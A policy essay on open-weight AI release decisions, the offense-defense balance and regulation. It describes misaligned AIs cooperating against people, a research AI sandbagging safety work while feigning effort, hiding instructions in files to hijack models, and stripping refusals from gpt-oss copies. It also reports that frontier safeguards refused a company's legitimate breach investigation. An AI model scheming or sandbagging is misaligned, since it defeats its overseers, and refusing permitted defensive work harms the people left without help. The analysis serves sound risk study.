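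Having several leading companies helps less if their models share the same faults. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's comments, the researcher Abram Demski pointed out that even hundreds of companies would be training AI with similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden added that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably cooperate against people and divide the spoils. Another participant suggested that one of them might instead side with people in return for most of the resources. But people would have no way to enforce the deal.

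**People may not use models for defence.** Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of caution about AI, asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of delusions brought on by chatbots, and why nobody had built it in advance. The technology to attempt it existed, but no company had enough reason to prioritise it.

The law also restricts defenders. In *AI 2027*-style takeovers, an attacking AI can spread to any server it can break into, while a company's defensive AI can't legally enter other people's machines to remove it. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) points out that even a police AI might have to wait until the attacker broke a law, and might have no authority abroad. But defenders have legal access to money, staff and help from the authorities, which could make up for some of this disadvantage.

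**The protection may not reach the target.** Papadatos told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In that case k, the share of defenders' AI gains that reaches the target, is low. Buterin's sensors and air filters have the same problem on a larger scale. A stronger AI might design them in an afternoon, but people would still have to make them and install them in millions of buildings.

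**The attacker may have a large advantage.** Biology is the clearest example because, as Anthropic's chief executive argues, a defence takes years to produce. An attacker may also need to succeed in only one area to take control. Suppose a takeover could succeed through any one of hacking, biology, persuasion, control of weapons or control of the economy, and defenders have an independent 95% chance of holding each. They would hold all five only about 77% of the time. Layers of defence are much less useful in this case than when an attacker has to get through every layer.

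Attackers have the advantage only in some areas. An intruder in a computer network has to go unnoticed at every stage, because the defender may need to notice only once, and a larger operation leaves more traces. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and hacking, concludes that the advantage varies from tool to tool, and that people can change the overall balance through the tools they choose to develop and deploy.

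### AI research

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, so a leading model's dispositions could affect its successors. A model might write training material, grade another model's answers, or design the tests used to decide whether a new model is safe. If it is careless or deceptive, it could pass some of that on to the new model, by accident or on purpose. This influence will grow if models do more of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company aims to build an automated AI researcher.

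Bad dispositions in a research model could be hard to notice. Kokotajlo expects that a misaligned AI could quietly neglect the research that would stop it, while making a show of working on less useful projects. Davidson suggested that a company could check for this by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, asking human experts for their own 50, and treating any good idea the AI left out as a warning. Kokotajlo doubted that staff would agree on which omissions were suspicious, and Davidson conceded that a company probably wouldn't go to this much trouble. A trustworthy model from another developer could help make the experts' list, even if it were some months behind the company's own model.

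A model's rank greatly affects how much it shapes later models, but it doesn't have to be the most capable in the world to shape them. A company uses the best model it has, which may rank third or tenth overall. Outside the big companies, people often start from published weights or train on the answers of published models. An open-weight model that trails the frontier can therefore still have more influence than any other on the models in its own family. A fault in its dispositions could spread to models whose makers never looked for it.

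Greenblatt estimated that faster AI research makes open releases harmful once algorithmic progress is perhaps 1.5 times faster. Algorithmic progress means improvements in the methods that get more ability out of the same computing power. Releases would also be harmful if they revealed important new methods that other leading developers didn't already know. Greenblatt might change this view if someone largely solved misalignment.

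It is easy to confuse this threshold with a faster pace of engineering. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times by the spring of 2026, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. But engineering is only one part of research. If it takes up a share f of researchers' time and AI makes it s times faster, the overall speed-up is:

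1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

| Share of time spent on engineering | Overall speed-up if s = 1.6 | Overall speed-up if s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 4.0 |

If s is 1.6, engineering would have to take up about 89% of researchers' time for research as a whole to go 1.5 times faster. The last column uses the average estimate from Anthropic's staff, who said Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Todd reports this figure in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* but is sceptical of it, because the survey was informal and favoured heavy users, and because an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Greenblatt's estimate of the true gain was again about 1.6 times. The table probably still overstates the speedup, since faster engineers have to wait for experiments to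 run.

Those estimates date from the spring, and closed models have improved a lot since then. METR later found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen faster, which suggests that the best closed models may have passed the threshold, though larger training budgets could explain part of the faster fall. If they passed it in September 2026 and open-weight models lag by four to six months, the first open-weight model would pass it between January and March 2027.

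However, a fixed threshold doesn't fully capture the effect of a release. A leading company gains little from a model weaker than its own, while developers who had nothing as good gain much more, so the release mainly helps those developers catch up. That would shorten the lead that defenders depend on, even if the frontier moved no faster. Greenblatt expected big companies and governments to lose interest in publishing such models anyway, and wasn't sure that campaigning against their release would be worthwhile.

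### Local contests

A model's global rank is its place among all AI systems, and its local rank is its place among those that can act in a particular situation. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company has no use for a stronger model on that company's servers. In many disputes, the strongest system present will be an open-weight model.

Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, describes the break-in. The intruders got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines. They collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the break-in by connecting separate warning signs.

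The company then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried commercial frontier models, including Claude Opus and Fable, according to CBS News. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because it meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the sensitive data inside the company. Using that model, it reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days.

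GLM-5.2 was weaker than both the models that had attacked Hugging Face and the models that refused to help, but this mattered little because it was available and could read the logs well enough. It didn't have to defeat the attackers, whom Hugging Face had already begun to contain, so the episode doesn't show that a trailing model can beat a frontier model in a direct contest. But it is a clear case of a model's dispositions mattering regardless of its global rank.

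GLM-5.2's willingness to handle dangerous material helped here, but it also makes the model useful to criminals. A model in this role must also keep following its operator, because an attacker can hide instructions in the files it reads. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking in CAISI's tests was therefore as relevant as its willingness to help.

The software developer Simon Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting people's ability to secure their software. Hugging Face was more cautious, saying it wasn't arguing against safeguards on closed models. It advised defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves.

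Developers of closed models can also change who has the strongest model in a given situation by changing who gets access. After the break-in, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted cyber defenders, which gives Hugging Face stronger models for its next investigation. Most small organisations aren't in such a programme, and some couldn't send their data to an outside company even if they were. For them, a good open-weight model may be the best one available for defence, and the attacker may be using the same model.

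### The five cases compared

An incident can belong to more than one row of this table. The break-in at Hugging Face began as reckless conduct during a test and became a local contest once the company started to defend itself.

| Case | Raw ability | Rank | Number of copies | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Decisive, along with access | Matters only where defenders' AI protects the target | Matters little, since one copy can be enough | Stops casual users but not determined ones |
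| Reckless conduct in ordinary work | Raises the damage from each incident | Hardly matters | Multiplies the number of incidents | Decisive |
| Contest for control | Can be enough by itself if the model can threaten an absolute hazard | Central if the stronger systems are trustworthy and people use them well | Allows more attempts | Decisive, unless a person supplies the goal |
| AI research | Has to be high enough to do useful research | Central, but within a company or family of models | Matters less than the number of models built from it | Decisive, because successors may inherit it |
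| Local contest | Has to be enough for the task | Local rank is central and global rank hardly matters | Matters only if the copies are present | Determines whether the model helps, refuses or does harm |

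## Should a release be judged by a fixed level or by what is already available?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can apply three tests:

- **Threshold test:** is the model below the danger threshold for each serious harm?
- **Lag test:** does it trail the best closed models?
- **Marginal test:** does it add little to what people can already download?

A model can easily pass one test for release and fail another. Suppose evaluators score ability at a dangerous task in points, with a danger threshold of 70, and the best closed model scores 85. Suppose also that a release "adds little" if it scores at most 5 points more than the best open-weight model already public.

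| Model | Score | Best open-weight model already public | Threshold test | Lag test | Marginal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 | 55 | Passes | Passes | Fails (adds 13) |
| B | 72 | 69 | Fails | Passes | Passes (adds 3) |
| C | 82 | 69 | Fails | Passes | Fails (adds 13) |

Model A is a big advance on what is public but stays below the threshold, while Model B crosses the threshold despite being hardly an advance. All three models pass the lag test, as almost every open-weight model will while closed developers stay ahead. Passing is somewhat reassuring about a relative hazard such as hacking, but it offers hardly any reassurance about a pandemic virus.

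### OpenAI's gpt-oss decision

OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 shows how a developer can combine these tests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made copies of the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could, rather than relying on refusal rates. They removed the copies' refusals, then trained them further in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who could spend at least $1 million on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

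They compared the altered copies with o3, then OpenAI's leading closed model, and with three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba:

| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the other three, and about equal on outside tests | No better on any test |
| Open-weight models | Usually the best, often by a small margin | No comparison |

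The altered gpt-oss scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1 on the outside tests, which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. In hacking tests, neither gpt-oss nor o3 got through any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code offline could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

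Wallace and colleagues argued that releasing gpt-oss added little risk, based on both its absolute capability and its capability relative to other open-weight models. They relied more on the relative comparison than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little after publishing weights. But the decision seems to have depended mostly on whether the model crossed a fixed threshold. OpenAI didn't compare gpt-oss with other open-weight models on hacking, and in biology the altered model did slightly better than they did. That small increase was acceptable because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. An altered gpt-oss that was no better than o3 overall should then be below "High" too.

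This reasoning depends on the judgement about o3, which could well be wrong. Greenblatt estimated a 35% chance that o3 was above such thresholds. Less than three weeks before the release, OpenAI had begun treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology.

The comparison with rival open-weight models erred in the opposite direction. OpenAI didn't retrain the rivals for harm, so it underestimated how dangerous they could become, and gpt-oss may have added even less danger than the study found. The results also suggest that mild filtering of training data may do little. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology material in gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction.

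In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI's decision depended on "a moving target" and had no outside oversight. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The objection is strongest against the relative comparison, because each new release raises the level against which the next one is judged.

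### What open-weight models have reached since

The level of what is already available has risen a long way. In August 2026, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 had already completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network once in ten attempts, and GLM-5.3 later broke into Firefox. A model that adds little to these two would pass the same marginal test as gpt-oss but be much more dangerous than gpt-oss.

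How much a model adds also depends on which ability evaluators measure. GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3 on the general index, so by that measure it added nothing. But it scored well ahead of Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, according to Z.ai's own results. A developer that checked only general ability would have missed the increase that mattered. Z.ai meant to improve the model's skill at finding flaws but, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, did not intend such a large improvement in exploiting them.

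### The case for marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond the risk from closed models or existing technology, such as web search. For example, a model's accurate answer about a dangerous virus adds no marginal risk if anyone can find the same information on Wikipedia.

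They recommend that anyone assessing a misuse risk take six steps:

1. Name the threat and the people likely to carry it out.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found that six were incomplete. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but they didn't show by themselves that open models had made anything worse.

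The method can also show that open models add risk. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone, and nobody has a good way to stop them.

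The best argument for judging a release by its marginal risk is that doing so directs restrictions towards harms the release would increase. This matters because restrictions also take away benefits. Kapoor and colleagues point out that open models help researchers reproduce each other's work, let companies keep private data on their own machines, and prevent a few developers from deciding for everyone what a model may say.

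The finding about software flaws also shows how quickly such an assessment can go out of date. It rested on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox came two and a half years later.

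Kapoor and colleagues don't present the method as a complete guide to release decisions. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or cover unforeseen dangers. They also leave out AI takeover. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still describes the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear.

Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. A spy agency that can steal a closed model's weights may gain nothing from a weaker open-weight model, while a small criminal group gains a lot. Zhang therefore wants developers to specify the attacker, including its skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and available time, before they run any tests.

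### The ratchet

The marginal test starts afresh with every release. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60, the danger threshold is 70, and five developers in turn publish a model 3 points better than the last:

| Release | Score | Added to the previous model | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 66 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 69 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 72 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 75 | 3 | 15 |

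Every release passes a 5-point marginal test, but together they add 15 points, a total that no developer weighed when deciding whether to release. The fourth takes open-weight models over the threshold. This can happen without bad faith, since each developer can truthfully say that its model changed little. Bengio and colleagues warn of this effect, and so do Wallace and colleagues in the study that justified releasing gpt-oss. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of small steps reaches a dangerous level without any obvious jump.

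The same increase in score also doesn't always add the same amount of risk, because a small gain in reliability can take a model from almost never completing a long attack to often completing it. Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal test in terms of risk, but developers mostly have scores. If a developer allows the same increase in score with every release, it may approve a release that causes most of the total harm.

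One way to stop the ratchet is to measure every release from a baseline fixed on a certain date. If the baseline stays at 60 and developers may add at most 10 points in total, the release that scores 72 fails. But that rule is the same as a fixed threshold of 70, so people who want a marginal-risk test to limit the total still have to choose a fixed level.

Under the lag test, the permitted level rises whenever closed developers release something better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warns that this could let standards weaken across the industry.

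### When an equal model is already public

Defenders of the marginal test have a good reply to the ratchet objection. Once a model that scores 72 is on thousands of computers, a developer that withholds another model with the same score gives up the benefits of releasing it and prevents almost no harm, because the first model is still available.

This is convincing when the two models are equal, but models with the same score can differ in ways that affect misuse. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to retrain and run, and how often it makes things up. A model that matches Kimi K3 but runs on one graphics chip would give far more people access to the same ability.

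The reply is weaker when no equally capable model exists yet and a developer merely expects someone else to publish one. Suppose each of several other developers has an independent 50% chance of doing so within a year. Withholding a model then has a 50% chance of keeping that level of ability out of circulation for the year if there is one other developer, 25% if there are two, and 3% if there are five. With five others, all six developers can reasonably say that their own restraint would probably achieve nothing, even though nobody could download such a model if all six held back. A common rule could solve this problem, which no single company's policy can do.

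Even a company acting alone can give defenders some time by withholding a model. If a rival publishes an equally capable model three months later, defenders have had three more months to prepare. The marginal test is therefore a reasonable guide when people can already download an equally capable model, but a poor one for the first model to cross a danger threshold.

### A lower line for open-weight models

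Z.ai and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI tried to combine the tests in a framework they published in November 2026. Tse and colleagues propose that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower measured ability than a closed model would. Evaluators can judge a closed model with its developer's filters and monitoring in place, but they have to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it.

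The framework doesn't specify how much lower the line should be. That depends partly on how evaluators test the model. Suppose the line for closed models is 70 and retraining typically adds 6 points. If evaluators test the published version, the line for open weights should be at most 64. If they have already retrained the model for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, its score includes those points, and lowering the line by 6 would count them twice. A smaller reduction would still make sense, because the developer can't monitor or withdraw the model after release.

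Tse and colleagues then sort models into three zones. Developers can publish a green-zone model in full. They should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, for example to approved researchers first, and suspend the release of a red-zone model. Because small increases add up, developers should periodically check whether the thresholds are still right. The thresholds can also change as society's defences improve, so a model that is too dangerous to publish today might be acceptable once companies that sell DNA screen their orders properly.

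The framework also uses the lag test to recommend how thoroughly to evaluate a model. Models that surpass the closed frontier get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while those well below it need only "simplified evaluation" and self-governance. Model B in the opening example trails the frontier by 13 points, so it might get only a light check despite being above the threshold. The framework would still call for suspending its release if evaluators noticed this, but they are less likely to notice it in a light check.

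The framework also excludes loss of control over AI, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This seems to conflict with the risk of autonomous replication, since publishing the weights removes the need to steal them.

Nobody can apply a lower threshold until companies have clearly stated the original one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's 2025 assessment, scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

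### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026, it first gave selected partners access to the model. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and that it planned to offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese company had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights before. Concordia AI wrote the November framework with Z.ai, so Wagner isn't entirely detached, but his claim is fairly easy to check because it is about public statements.

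Screening and verification protect only the service that Z.ai runs itself. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. The lasting effect was therefore to give partners the model two weeks early. If defenders need 12 months and the lag is five, two extra weeks reduce the exposure from seven months to six and a half.

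Z.ai announced the approximate release date before it had finished its safety assessments, which suggests that it saw the delay as time to prepare rather than time to decide whether to release the model. While it was still holding back the main model, Z.ai also published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which later built a browser attack in Anthropic's tests.

### The July letter and Anthropic's answer

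Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 started a dispute in the United States over whether the government should restrict open-weight models. An open letter against restrictions, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that prohibition is the wrong response, because attackers can also break into closed models and relying on a few of those models creates single points of failure for a country.

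The letter favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This makes sense for fraud or ordinary hacking, where harm appears gradually and governments can adjust their rules as they learn, but it is a bad rule for an absolute hazard such as a pandemic, because proof of harm would come too late to recall the weights.

Google and OpenAI signed late and Anthropic didn't sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Many signatories also have commercial interests, since they sell the chips and servers that open-weight models run on. Although OpenAI signed, its president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably make the threat grow significantly faster,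 and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page.

In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denies ever supporting a ban. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones who might build weapons. He wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation. He also wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

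That last proposal is a threshold test that applies to every model, whatever its rank. It would also address the coordination problem, since every developer would face the same rule. But Amodei doesn't say what result should count as failing, or what should happen to a model that fails. He accepts that the testing would have to be global, because people anywhere can download a model published in a country that doesn't require testing.

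Amodei hopes some models could pass after their developers remove the dangerous parts. Researchers at Anthropic and AE Studio have worked on training methods that put selected abilities in separate modules, which a developer could leave out of the published weights. Tse and colleagues note that such methods have so far worked only at small scale.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would combine the same kind of test with a duty to publish. American companies want permission to cooperate on security without breaking competition law. Under the proposal, they would get it in return for releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The schedule would pressure evaluators to pass models on time, so this proposal needs a clear threshold even more than Amodei's does.

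### Do current rules reach open releases?

In August 2026, the White House completed a framework for testing powerful models before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the framework covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and that submission would be voluntary even for those. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. Both relied on unnamed people familiar with the policy, because the government hadn't published it. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review excludes US open-weight models") adds that open-weight models might face review later if there were a breakthrough in their capabilities.

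The framework exempts open-weight models, which in effect applies the lag test to the whole category. It focuses on the most capable models, which are closed, and leaves out the models that nobody can correct after release.

| Rules | Do they reach open-weight releases? | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| US federal framework, August 2026 | No, at least at first | Voluntary testing of leading closed models |
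| California's SB 53 | They cover large frontier developers | A published safety policy, with fines of up to $1 million for each breach of it |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Partly, including models that pose systemic risk | Evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Guidance from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee | Yes, as recommendations | Shared rules, warnings to users and a list of prohibited uses |

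The European rules go furthest. The AI Act partly exempts open models, but Tse and colleagues explain that developers of openly licensed models with systemic risk must still test them and report serious incidents. Even so, Zhang finds that governments have mostly required transparency about biological and hacking risks without prescribing specific technical measures. California's law has a similar weakness, because it fines companies for breaking their own policies, and it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague threshold.

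Chinese policy has favoured open release. The Wire China reports that the day after Kimi K3 appeared, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", but suggests that limits may now be necessary.

Bengio and colleagues point out that it is also unclear who should be held responsible for the harm when someone alters a published model. Under the European code, a person who significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk becomes its legal provider, with a provider's duties. This rule could be effective against a company that sells a modified model, but it will do little about an anonymous user who removes the refusals and posts the result.
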